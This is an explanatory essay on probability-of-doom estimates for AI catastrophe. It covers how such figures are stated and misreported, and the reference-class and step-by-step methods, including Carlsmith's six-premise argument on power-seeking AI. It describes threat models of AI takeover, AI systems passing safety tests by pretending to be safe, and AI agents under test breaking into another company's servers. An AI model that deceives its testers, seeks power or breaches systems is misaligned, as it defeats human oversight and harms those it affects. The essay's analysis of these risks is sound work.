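# Probability-of-doom estimates: how they are made, whether they are supported, and the risk of not building AI

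## What probability-of-doom figures are and how they became common

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The exact event and the deadline vary from speaker to speaker. Researchers, company heads, politicians and podcast hosts give figures ranging from practically zero to more than 99%. The term was used mostly by a small circle of people who worry about AI or argue with those who do, until it became widely known in September 2026.

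On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, after three years training models there and at its rival OpenAI. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than the most capable people. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their builders intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, quoted Hubinger's estimate of that risk, which was then widely repeated: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In a follow-up, he called the risk from present models low and said he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better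 AI systems.

### Who said 10%

The 10% figure is Hubinger's, and he offered it as a personal view. Coxon gave no number. In his thread, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces at length, the closest he comes is saying that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". This describes what other people believe, and "could" does not specify a probability. In a later BBC interview, he spoke of a "strong chance" that everyone could die if progress does not slow, according to Business Today's *'Strong chance that we could all die'*.

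Several outlets confused Coxon with Hubinger, who gave the estimate. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, names the wrong man in the headline but correctly credits Hubinger in the text. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* also credits Hubinger, but the summary at the top attributes his opinion to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and changes the deadline to "this decade". Live Terminal's *Experts weigh in as researcher says AI has more than 10% chance*, a repost of a CNBC story, attributes the number to an unnamed "researcher" in the headline and opens with Coxon quitting, so readers could easily assume he was the researcher.

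The error in the date is more serious than the error in the name. Hubinger's "next decade" runs to September 2036, whereas Coxon's "end of the decade" means 2030. If the risk were spread evenly over Hubinger's ten years, a 10% risk would be about 4% by the end of 2030. Hubinger presumably does not think it is spread evenly, since he ties it to a technology that does not exist yet, but nothing he wrote supports 10% by 2030.

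Other people at Anthropic expressed similar concern without giving a figure. Samuel Marks, who leads a team there working on how to supervise very capable AI, wrote that developers believe the technology could cause extinction or something similarly bad within a few years, and that more senior staff tend to worry more. The same article, International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, reports that the computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, said she was shocked but also that some of the messaging could be marketing ahead of the companies' share listings. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning repairman about climate change.

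### From a forum comment to the evening news

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is a comment of 25 May 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and, increasingly, AI. The comment is credited to the programmer Tim Tyler, who used the term for doom of any kind. He wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, called the end of the world probably the most repeated wrong prediction of all time, and suspected that attention-seeking explained much of this. His example was the astronomer Martin Rees, who had put a probability of 0.5 in a book and got noticed for it. His other targets included Al Gore and the Doomsday Clock. One reader replied that the world's survival so far proves nothing, since nobody could have observed the alternative. Another said that there are now plausible ways for the world to end.

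A year later he used the term again, about AI, to suggest that an organisation that raises money to save the world is a poor source of estimates of the danger. A forum member who searched for uses after 2010 found none until late 2021. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, who may well have reinvented the term, used it then in a published discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI.

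OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and that spring well-known scientists began publicly attaching numbers to their warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, left Google and said that the technology was becoming dangerous. On 3 May, Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) reported the view of Paul Christiano, who had run alignment research at OpenAI. The Independent gave his estimate as 50% the same day. Both numbers were his, but they were for different outcomes. In a post the week before, Christiano had put roughly 20% on AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future, and roughly 50% on humanity irreversibly messing up its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI.

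That July, the Australian broadcaster ABC described p(doom) as a dark in-joke that had turned serious, and in December the New York Times introduced it to readers as Silicon Valley's grim new metric. The interview show Doom Debates made "What's your P(Doom)?" its tagline. In 2024, an Australian rock band named its record label after the term.

In September 2026, probability-of-doom estimates reached a much larger audience, one that had never heard researchers talk this way, although insiders had been saying much the same for years. Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times on 23 September, called the term "suddenly mainstream" but was not sure why Hubinger's post in particular had drawn such a strong reaction. He suggested it might be the timing, since AI agents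 under test at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face's servers in July, or possibly Hubinger's cheerful exclamation mark. Axios observed that people inside a laboratory may use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent, while people outside hear it as they would a safety officer's report of a fault.

### Six public figures

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is among those at the low end. Forlini (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he has "zero concerns" about human extinction. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, is at the high end. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his figure as 99.99%, without quoting him. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is between them.

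| Speaker | Date | Figure | Event named | Derivation offered | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | October 2026 | Near 0%, no number ("zero concerns") | Human extinction | None; he calls any figure a wild guess | Forlini; Axios |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans within ten years | Reasons for worry, no calculation | CBS News |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable"; elsewhere 10–20% | Human extinction, in Axios' wording | None; he calls such numbers gut feeling | Harford; Axios |
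| Paul Christiano | May 2023 | 10–20% | AI takeover with many or most people dead | Separate figures for different outcomes, in his own post | Fortune |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Reported September 2026 | 99.99% | "Doom", not further specified | None reported | Axios |

The estimates in the table are not all for the same event. Amodei's is for things going "really, really badly", which could leave most people alive, while Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is for the death of everyone, so the table doesn't show that Amodei is the more frightened of the two. Hinton said in 2024 that his independent impression was above 50%, but that his estimate was 10–20% all things considered. Newspapers repeat the lower estimate.

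Some people explain part of how they reached their estimates. Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told ABC in July 2023 that he had arrived at about 20%. Among his inputs were a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade and a better-than-even chance that, at that point, either AI or people using it would turn it against humanity at scale. Multiplying those two gives more than 25%, so something else in his reasoning must have lowered the figure. Still, critics can say which input they think is wrong, which they can't do with an unexplained estimate such as "25% really, really badly".

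### What kind of number this is

Bengio's second input is a conditional probability, the chance of one thing on the assumption that another happens. Suppose someone thinks advanced AI (AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work) has a 50% chance of arriving by some date, and that doom has a 20% chance if it does. They can honestly report their p(doom) as 20% if advanced AI arrives, or as 10% overall. People often give one figure when asked for the other, which is misleading. Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, was speaking conditionally when he wrote that he expects permanent loss of control *if* companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment. He did not say in that sentence how likely he thinks they are to do so.

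An "existential catastrophe" is a disaster from which humanity can never recover. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, but it doesn't qualify because the population recovered. Extinction does qualify, and so does a world in which everyone lives but nobody can ever again change who, or what, is in charge. This is why AI takeover can count as doom even if nobody dies.

Many people learn probability as a frequency. For example, an insurer charges a nineteen-year-old driver more because it has counted the crashes of other nineteen-year-olds. Those other drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a frequency. The forecaster has some choice of class, since the same young man might also drive in a quiet village and own a slow car, and each class gives a different rate. The obvious reference class for human extinction is empty, because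 humans have never gone extinct.

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number for how strongly someone believes something. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* compares it to watching a match between two teams that have never met and thinking that team A has a 20% chance of winning. There are no past results to count, but a spectator who believes this should be just willing to stake $4 against a friend's $1 that team A will lose. She would gain $1 four times in five and lose $4 one time in five, so on average she would break even. If she would only bet at much better odds, she doesn't really believe that team A's chance is 20%.

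Betting also exposes inconsistent beliefs. Someone who gives doom a 10% chance and survival a 95% chance should value a ticket that pays $1 on doom at 10 cents and one that pays $1 on survival at 95 cents. If he buys both at those prices, he spends $1.05 and gets back $1, so he loses five cents whatever happens. This argument applies to one-time events as much as to rolls of dice.

Someone who bets on extinction cannot collect if they win. Paying in advance partly solves this: the doubter pays $90 today and receives $100 in ten years if humanity survives, which breaks even at a 10% chance of doom. But ordinary interest on $90 over ten years would far exceed the $10 gain, so such bets are only a rough measure of what people believe.

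The other way to give a one-off probability some meaning is to check the forecaster's calibration. Over a year, if it rains on about three in ten of the days for which a weather forecaster said 30%, her next 30% deserves to be taken at face value. Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts, so a p(doom) has to be judged by its author's record on other questions. It is far from clear how far that record justifies trusting a p(doom). Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that no field has any record of predicting AI-caused extinction.

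The main reason to use numbers is that words are even less precise. Asked for her p(doom), Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she was an optimist. When the interviewer asked if that meant zero, she said it was more like 15%. Without the follow-up, a listener could have assumed her estimate was close to LeCun's, when it is close to Hinton's. The second digit means little, since people's answers vary with whatever is on their minds that day, but the difference between one in a thousand and one in seven is larger than that variation.

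Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Nobody sensible would board without asking where the number came from. But the comparison omits the risk of not building advanced AI. A passenger who refuses to board can go home and be fairly safe, while humanity without advanced AI would still face nuclear weapons, pandemics, asteroids and ageing. A figure like Hubinger's therefore raises the questions of what supports it and what the matching figure is for a world that never builds advanced AI.

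## Stating what the figure is a probability of

Nobody can judge whether "10%" is well supported without knowing what it is the probability of. That depends on the event, the deadline, whether the speaker assumes that someone builds advanced AI, and what the speaker expects people to do about the danger in the meantime. Hubinger gave both an event and a deadline, which most people don't.

### The event and the deadline

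Some people who define doom as extinction put their p(doom) near zero even though they think AI could well kill 99.999% of humanity, because they expect the AI to keep a few thousand humans for science. In the forum discussion *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, one contributor gives a single-digit percentage if doom means that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone, and a higher one if it means human extinction or disempowerment from any cause.

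A less extreme event is the death of at least a tenth of humanity, today about 800 million people. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord mentions this as one definition of a global catastrophe in a 2020 Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice*. He thinks the Black Death may have met it, whereas the 1918 flu killed only a few percent. Anyone's figure for this event should be at least as high as their figure for extinction, which would include it. It could be lower than their figure for takeover, because a takeover might kill nobody.

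The broadest event is the loss of most of the value the future could have had, which is close to what Ord means by an existential catastrophe. What counts as such a loss depends on what the speaker values. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might not count painless extinction as a loss.

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" at about one in ten over the next hundred years. Ord defines his terms, but the forum writer MichaelA, in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, still couldn't tell which disasters the figure covers. It clearly includes an AI that schemes to seize power, but it may or may not include one that faithfully serves a tyrant, one that makes a catastrophic mistake while trying to help, or one that makes nuclear war more likely as a side effect. If Ord left those out and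 they are not negligible, his total for AI should be higher than one in ten.

In a 2023 post, Christiano broke his estimates down further than the newspapers did. He gave a 22% probability of AI takeover at some point. He gave a 20% probability that most people would die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11 points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars. He gave a 46% probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future in that period, which combined the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for other deaths, and 15 for outcomes like a permanent dystopia or humanity driving itself crazy. He also said that these were best guesses and that an answer of 50% one day might be 33% or 66% on another.

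The 50% figure that newspapers reported was the probability of doom "shortly after you have AI systems that are human level", as quoted in TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*. It is tied to the arrival of human-level AI and not to a calendar date, so someone who expects human-level AI in 2090 could agree with it without expecting doom in their lifetime.

Deadlines also vary. "This century" can mean the next 74 years or the next hundred. The podcaster Lex Fridman reportedly uses p(doom) for the chance that AI will ever kill everyone. Someone can give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100 without contradiction if they think advanced AI will require new methods and will be hard to control. It also matters whether the deadline is for the deaths or for the point of no return, since AI could take over before a 2060 deadline and people could die after it.

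Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at no less than 9%, so extinction by 2050 accounts for at least three-quarters of his probability of doom. For Christiano, most people soon die in 20 out of 46 bad futures, or 43%. By "most" he means more than half, so the share for extinction is presumably lower. Buterin thinks doom is less likely than Christiano does, but more likely to kill everyone if it comes.

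### One set of beliefs, several figures

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 70% chance that someone will build advanced AI by 2060, a 30% chance that AI will take over if they do, and a 50% chance that humans will go extinct if AI takes over. For simplicity, assume she thinks AI could cause extinction only in this way. If a friend asks for her p(doom), she could honestly give several different answers.

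| Her answer | Event | Condition | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | AI takeover | Given advanced AI by 2060 | Stated directly |
| 21% | AI takeover | Overall, from AI built by 2060 | 0.7 × 0.3 |
| 15% | Extinction | Given advanced AI by 2060 | 0.3 × 0.5 |
| 10.5% | Extinction | Overall, from AI built by 2060 | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 |
| 4.5% | Extinction within ten years | Overall, with a 30% chance of advanced AI by then | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 |

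Her highest answer, 30%, is nearly seven times her lowest, 4.5%, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything. If one newspaper prints the higher figure and another prints the lower, readers will think the figures come from two different people, an alarmist and a moderate.

The ten-year figure depends on two further assumptions. The first is that takeover and extinction would follow soon after the AI arrives, since otherwise some of the 4.5% would fall after the ten years. The second is that AI built early is no more dangerous than AI built late. She may well doubt the second, because an early arrival leaves less time to prepare. If she puts the chance of takeover at 40% for AI that arrives within ten years, the ten-year extinction figure rises to 6%. To keep her overall takeover figure at 21%, she must then put the chance at 22.5% for AI that arrives between then and 2060.

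Her 30% for takeover also includes a guess about what governments will do. Suppose she thinks they are equally likely to impose strict controls in time or to leave the companies much as they are, and she puts takeover at 10% with the controls and 50% without them. The average is 30%. If someone asks for the risk on the present course, without the controls, her takeover figure is 50% and her overall extinction figure is 17.5%, assuming the controls don't affect when the AI arrives.

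### The assumed response

Christiano's and Ord's estimates both depend on how much people do to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano put the probability that humans build AI systems that take over at 15%, allowing for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent it. If nobody made any effort, he thought it would be more like 50%. Ord's estimate of one in six for existential catastrophe from all causes this century also assumes that humanity will take the danger seriously and act. He thinks the risk would be about twice that under business as usual.

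A low forecast therefore can't show that regulation is unnecessary, because the forecaster may have been counting on regulation. A reader commenting on an article by the political writer Richard Hanania made this point, saying that some optimists surely expect governments to ban or seriously curb the technology. In the example above, a minister who hears "30%" and scraps the planned controls as excessive raises the probability to 50%. Similarly, if a forecaster gives a high figure such as 95% but means "unless governments act", the figure isn't evidence that government action is pointless.

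One remedy is to ask everyone to estimate the risk without mitigation. Climate scientists can model a world in which nobody cuts emissions for the climate's sake, then compare it with one in which people do. The estimate is simpler for an asteroid, because its path doesn't depend on what people do unless they try to deflect it, and the chance of deflecting it can be worked out separately.

AI has no such baseline. A reader's comment under the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains why. If the forecaster leaves out human activity, there is no AI and so no risk. If the forecaster assumes that companies make AI more capable but no more controllable, the scenario is unrealistic. Customers want systems that do what they ask, so companies already do some of what safety researchers would call mitigation as part of ordinary product development. Christiano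 had this problem with his own 50% estimate, admitting that it wasn't clear what "no effort" would mean or how to separate voluntary measures from regulation.

The commenter goes too far in concluding that this makes probabilities of AI catastrophe entirely useless. Another reader replied that a factory farmer has a financial reason to keep cows alive, but that doesn't make him treat them well. Similarly, a company can make its product obedient enough to sell without making it safe at far higher levels of ability. More importantly, a forecaster doesn't need a world without mitigation, because she can give her figure for a realistic course, such as one with today's laws and the companies' present safety practices. She should allow for ordinary technical progress, because whoever builds superintelligence probably won't use exactly today's methods. The result is less tidy than a climate baseline,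 but other people can tell what she assumed.

Naming the response also helps readers interpret a change in somebody's estimate. Ord points out that the outlook on climate change has improved for two reasons. People's actions brought emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which lowered the risk. Scientists also found evidence that temperatures are less sensitive to emissions than they had feared, so that part of the risk had been lower all along. If a researcher's p(doom) falls from 20% to 10% because governments passed new laws, repealing them could push it back up, but repeal might make little difference if her estimate fell because controlling AI turned out to be easier than she thought.

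### Whether to keep the term

Some of the strongest objections to "p(doom)" come from people who think AI may well kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is one of them. He thinks people would learn more from each other by asking instead what minimum policy would be enough to prevent extinction. He was already wary of turning hunches into percentages in 2008, when he wrote that, in most cases, numbers should come from numbers.

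His replacement question also has problems. It doesn't specify whose policy, and a treaty, an American regulation and an agreement among company heads are very different. Several measures might be enough together when none would be enough alone. No policy brings the risk to exactly zero, so people still need some probability in mind to decide what counts as "prevent". One critic compared it to asking, in 1920, for the minimum policy that would stop Germany invading France in the next fifty years. It would have been more useful to ask which policies favoured peace, and how.

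Others on the forums where the term "p(doom)" developed have called for people to stop using it, mainly because it sounds more precise than it is. Everyone knows that "worried about AI" is vague, but a listener who hears "40%" may think he understands the speaker when he has a different event and a different decade in mind. Critics also say that explicit probabilities put off most people outside these circles, and that a high p(doom) has become a sign of membership in them.

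Another complaint is that the term encourages fatalism, because it treats the speaker as a spectator who can't affect the outcome. One critic imagines telling his wife that they have an 8% chance of divorcing within five years. She might take this as a lack of commitment and answer with 14%, and the forecasts themselves could end the marriage. Similarly, a company head who predicts that rivals won't slow down is also telling them that he doesn't expect to either.

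People who keep the term mostly accept that it is vague but say it still gets people to answer. Liron Shapira, who hosts *Doom Debates*, says more than a third of his guests reject the range from 10% to 90%, often in favour of something like 0.1%. Knowing where a guest stands tells him a lot about which policies they will support. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball on the show, Tegmark gave more than 90% and Ball less than 0.1%, and Shapira thought this explained most of their disagreement about policy. Another defender points out that asking AI safety researchers for a number can reveal that they expect to die from AI, because many are cheerful in conversation and, if asked about the risk, call it only "high", as a climate scientist would with warming.

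One reply to the concern about fatalism is that hardly anyone can change the outcome much alone, so a private forecast needn't depend on the forecaster's own choices. This reply works for a blogger, but much less well for the head of an AI company or a government, or for a large group of people who will all act on the same forecast.

The case against using the bare number is much stronger than the case against asking for one. Nearly all the confusion goes away when the speaker adds the four missing details, and naming the response makes clear that the outcome depends on what people do. The term also puts off outsiders, but that is a separate problem, and probably a smaller one now that the news has covered the term widely.

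### A well-stated figure

A full statement could take this form:

> As of *date*, *speaker* puts the chance of *event* by *deadline* at *figure or range*, *given advanced AI or overall*, assuming *human response*.

Hubinger's post, as CBS News quotes it, supplies enough for the first half. The rest has to be guessed:

> As of 9 September 2026, Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans by September 2036 at more than 10%, taking into account the different things companies and governments might do.

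The natural reading is that his figure is an overall probability, since he wrote "within the next decade" without adding a condition. If he meant the risk given superintelligence, his overall figure would probably be lower.

It is harder to guess what response to the risk Hubinger was assuming. He said that Anthropic was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence, so he may have meant the risk if things carry on as they are. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, changed "more than 10%" to "10%", and the article's summary added "without proper safeguards", a phrase that isn't in the sentence where Hubinger gives his estimate. If he was allowing for the safeguards he expects, his figure without them would be higher.

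## Working out a figure from past cases or from a chain of steps

Most people who state a p(doom), including Hubinger, offer no calculation. Those who do calculate mostly either count how often similar things have happened before, or break the catastrophe down into steps, estimate the chance of each one and multiply the results.

### Past cases

Counting works well for asteroids. Nobody has seen an impact large enough to end civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones, and they know that more powerful impacts are rarer. Suppose, as an invented example, that an impact with ten times the energy is eight times rarer. If impacts of a certain size happen about once a year, one with a thousand times the energy should happen about every 500 years, and one with a million times the energy about every 260,000 years.

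Scientists also need to know how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explains that they can use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to calculate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin the world's harvests. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that experts put the yearly probability of a large impact at about one in a billion. Extrapolating from small asteroids to large ones is fairly safe because both obey the same physics and asteroids don't adapt to efforts to deflect them.

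A forum commenter has tried something similar with wars and epidemics. The commenter looked at how yearly death tolls have varied as a share of world population, and argued that human extinction is orders of magnitude less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity in one year. The same pattern might be expected to hold for AI, since an AI would probably kill people largely through conflict or disease. One answer is that an AI trying to get rid of people might keep killing after it had won and search for survivors, whereas armies usually stop once they have won and viruses don't seek out the people they missed.

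Other people have proposed reference classes that look closer to AI, such as the extinction of species. A mammal species typically lasts something like a million years, which would make the chance of human extinction about one in 10,000 per century. But someone could narrow the class to species that have had to live alongside a much more intelligent one, and those species have fared far worse. The survival of chimpanzees, for example, now depends on what people decide, even though chimpanzees are stronger than people.

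The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the chimpanzee comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never had any power over them. More importantly, people will have a good deal of control over how they build AI, which chimpanzees did not have over how humans evolved.

Another proposed class is large economic transformations. There have arguably been two on the scale people expect from advanced AI, the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and humanity stayed in charge through both. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record. With no catastrophes in two real cases, it gives a one in four chance of catastrophe next time. If the class is fifty major inventions, the same rule gives one in 52,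 or just under 2%. Both figures depend very little on historical evidence, and they differ mostly because of the choice of what to count.

The third class is accidents that kill many people, such as chemical leaks and dam failures. These show how often safety systems fail and how readily companies cut corners, but not what happens when the thing that has gone wrong is trying to stay out of control. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination, though hard to clean up, doesn't try to prevent the cleanup.

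In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all three classes. They say that AI risk is so uncertain because we don't know whether anyone can develop superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it, and that we can learn nothing about either from these past cases.

They also concede that this is a matter of degree. No event has one correct reference class. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever done so, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They reply that AI extinction is much further from any precedent than a Greek exit was. They suggest that an insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might vary by 20% depending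 on which past data it uses. For AI, the classes above give estimates from 25% to one in 10,000, although these aren't all for the same event.

I would be too quick, though, to throw away past cases altogether.

A class of past cases that is useless for estimating the probability of the whole catastrophe can still help with one step toward it, such as whether governments would respond in time to warnings about AI. Climate change is a relevant case for that step. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and broadly agreed about it by the 1980s, but emissions still haven't been brought under control.

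### Carlsmith's six steps

A forecaster with a reliable theory wouldn't need past cases. In one Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Narayanan and Kapoor use the story to show how much a forecaster would have to know. Nobody has such a theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the brain, but the assumptions are shaky and the result doesn't show how likely loss of control is. People who break the problem into steps therefore have to use their own judgement for each one.

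Carlsmith did this most thoroughly, in a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans and understand what they could do with power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He worries that a system with slightly wrong goals may try to take power, because power helps with almost any goal.

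His argument has six premises, all about what happens by 2070. Each percentage is conditional on the premises before it.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
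| 4. Some systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith takes the 65% for the first premise from his own forecast of AI progress and doesn't defend it in the report. He gives the second premise a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of specialised systems might be able to do the work without any of them planning strategically.

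He finds the third premise harder to judge. Developers today train systems until they behave well on tests, without directly controlling or understanding what goals the systems end up with, and a system that passes may behave differently in use. But testing should catch many problems, and regulation and liability, among other things, give companies reasons not to release a system that might turn on them. A system could get released by pretending to be safe, but only if it cares about being released and nobody notices the deception.

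Carlsmith thinks that if dangerous systems are tempting to use, less careful companies will probably use them and put pressure on the others to follow. But $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he expects smaller failures to serve as warnings first. He gives the fifth premise only 40% because even damage on that scale is far short of the permanent defeat of humanity. He says he hasn't thought much about the last premise.

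He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit the six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, but didn't give new figures for the premises. Greater confidence that AI is coming can't explain the whole change, because raising the first premise to 100% and leaving the rest as they were gives a product of only 7.9%. To pass 10% by changing a single premise, he would have had to raise the third or the fifth from 40% to about 78%.

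Small changes to the figures change the result a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives 12%, and lowering each by ten points gives 1.8%. Carlsmith tried low and high values of his own and got results from about 1% to about 40%. He says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about. The calculation shows which beliefs his estimate depends on, but it doesn't make the estimate precise.

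### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy invited other people to review the report and asked them for rough subjective probabilities in its *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Carlsmith collected the published comments in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), which now lists twelve reviewers, including philosophers, computer scientists and AI safety researchers. One of them, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agrees in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the risk by 2070 is at least 5% but calls that number much too low.

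Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had a group of superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate predictions, work through the same premises. Carlsmith (2023) reports in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that their overall figure was 1%, compared with his original 5%.

They differed from him most over what happens after people start using dangerous systems. They put the chance of the trillion-dollar failures at 25%, compared with his 65%; the chance of those failures growing into the defeat of humanity at 5%, compared with his 40%; and the chance of that defeat being an existential catastrophe at 40%, compared with his 95%. The largest gap is therefore over whether people could recover from a very serious AI failure. Studying how well people could contain such a failure would do more to settle the argument than another forecast of when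 advanced AI will arrive.

The superforecasters' figures don't multiply to the 1% total they reported. The last three multiply to 0.5%, so the product would be only 0.5% even if the group had been certain of the first three premises. This is probably because the summary combines the forecasters' answers separately for each question. For example, if three people estimate two steps, they might answer 10% and 10%, 5% and 60%, and 60% and 5%. The middle answer for each step is 10%, which gives a total of 1%, but the three people's own totals are 1%, 3% and 3%, so the middle total is 3%.

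The superforecasters also answered a shorter version. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, and the chance that out-of-control AGI causes an existential catastrophe by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070, at 6%. Multiplying these gives 2.4%. The later deadline may explain some of the difference from 1%, and so may the smaller number of questions. Carlsmith wrote that he hadn't moved far towards the group's view.

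### Whether multiplying steps gives too low an answer

Yudkowsky has criticised arguments like Carlsmith's under the name "multiple-stage fallacy". People rarely feel comfortable giving any single step more than about 90%. Someone who gives 90% to every step gets an overall probability of 53% with six steps, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty, so dividing the same story into more steps makes it seem less likely.

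A related mistake is to forget that the probability of each step should assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control. If it is hard, the safety tests fail with 90% probability, and so does the emergency response. If it is easy, each fails with 10% probability. Each therefore has a 50% chance of failing overall, and someone who multiplies 50% by 50% would put the chance that both fail at 25%. The right answer is 41%, because failed tests are strong evidence that control is hard, in which case the emergency response is also likely to fail. Carlsmith means his figures to be conditional in this way, but he accepts that it's difficult to imagine properly what one would believe after several alarming things had happened.

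Catastrophe could also come by a route outside the chain. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or somebody might release one by accident. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI. The figure excludes other disasters, such as a small group using obedient AI to take permanent control.

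Soares thinks this framing is backwards, and that it is more natural to see many separate ways for things to go wrong than a single story in which everything has to. Another reviewer complained that Carlsmith asks how humanity might suffer a catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Surviving to 2070 doesn't mean that the danger has passed. Someone who asks how humanity could reach safety has to list the things that must all go *right*, and multiplying their probabilities lowers the estimated chance of survival. In the discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, a reader objected that a 5% risk of disaster means 95% confidence that there won't be one, which seemed far too high.

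The objection about confidence is strong only if there is already some reason to expect disaster, since people are rightly 95% confident that many specific things won't happen. An AI takeover could also fail in many separate ways. For example, one forum commenter wrote that people could cut the power, the AI might not get access to a laboratory, or an untested weapon might not work. Some of these obstacles would block several plans at once, so a long list of possible plans doesn't make success nearly certain.

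Carlsmith defends his six steps by arguing that using fewer can hide the fact that several things must all happen. Someone who directly estimates the chance that AI takes over by 2070 may picture a vivid story and forget how many things it requires. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again comes to about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, since he says he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six. A better test would give the long and short versions to different people who had seen neither.

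He also mentions two reasons his estimate might be too high rather than too low. Detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, often in ways nobody discussed at the time. And most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. It isn't clear which of the known problems with his method matter most.

### Multiplying the ways to survive

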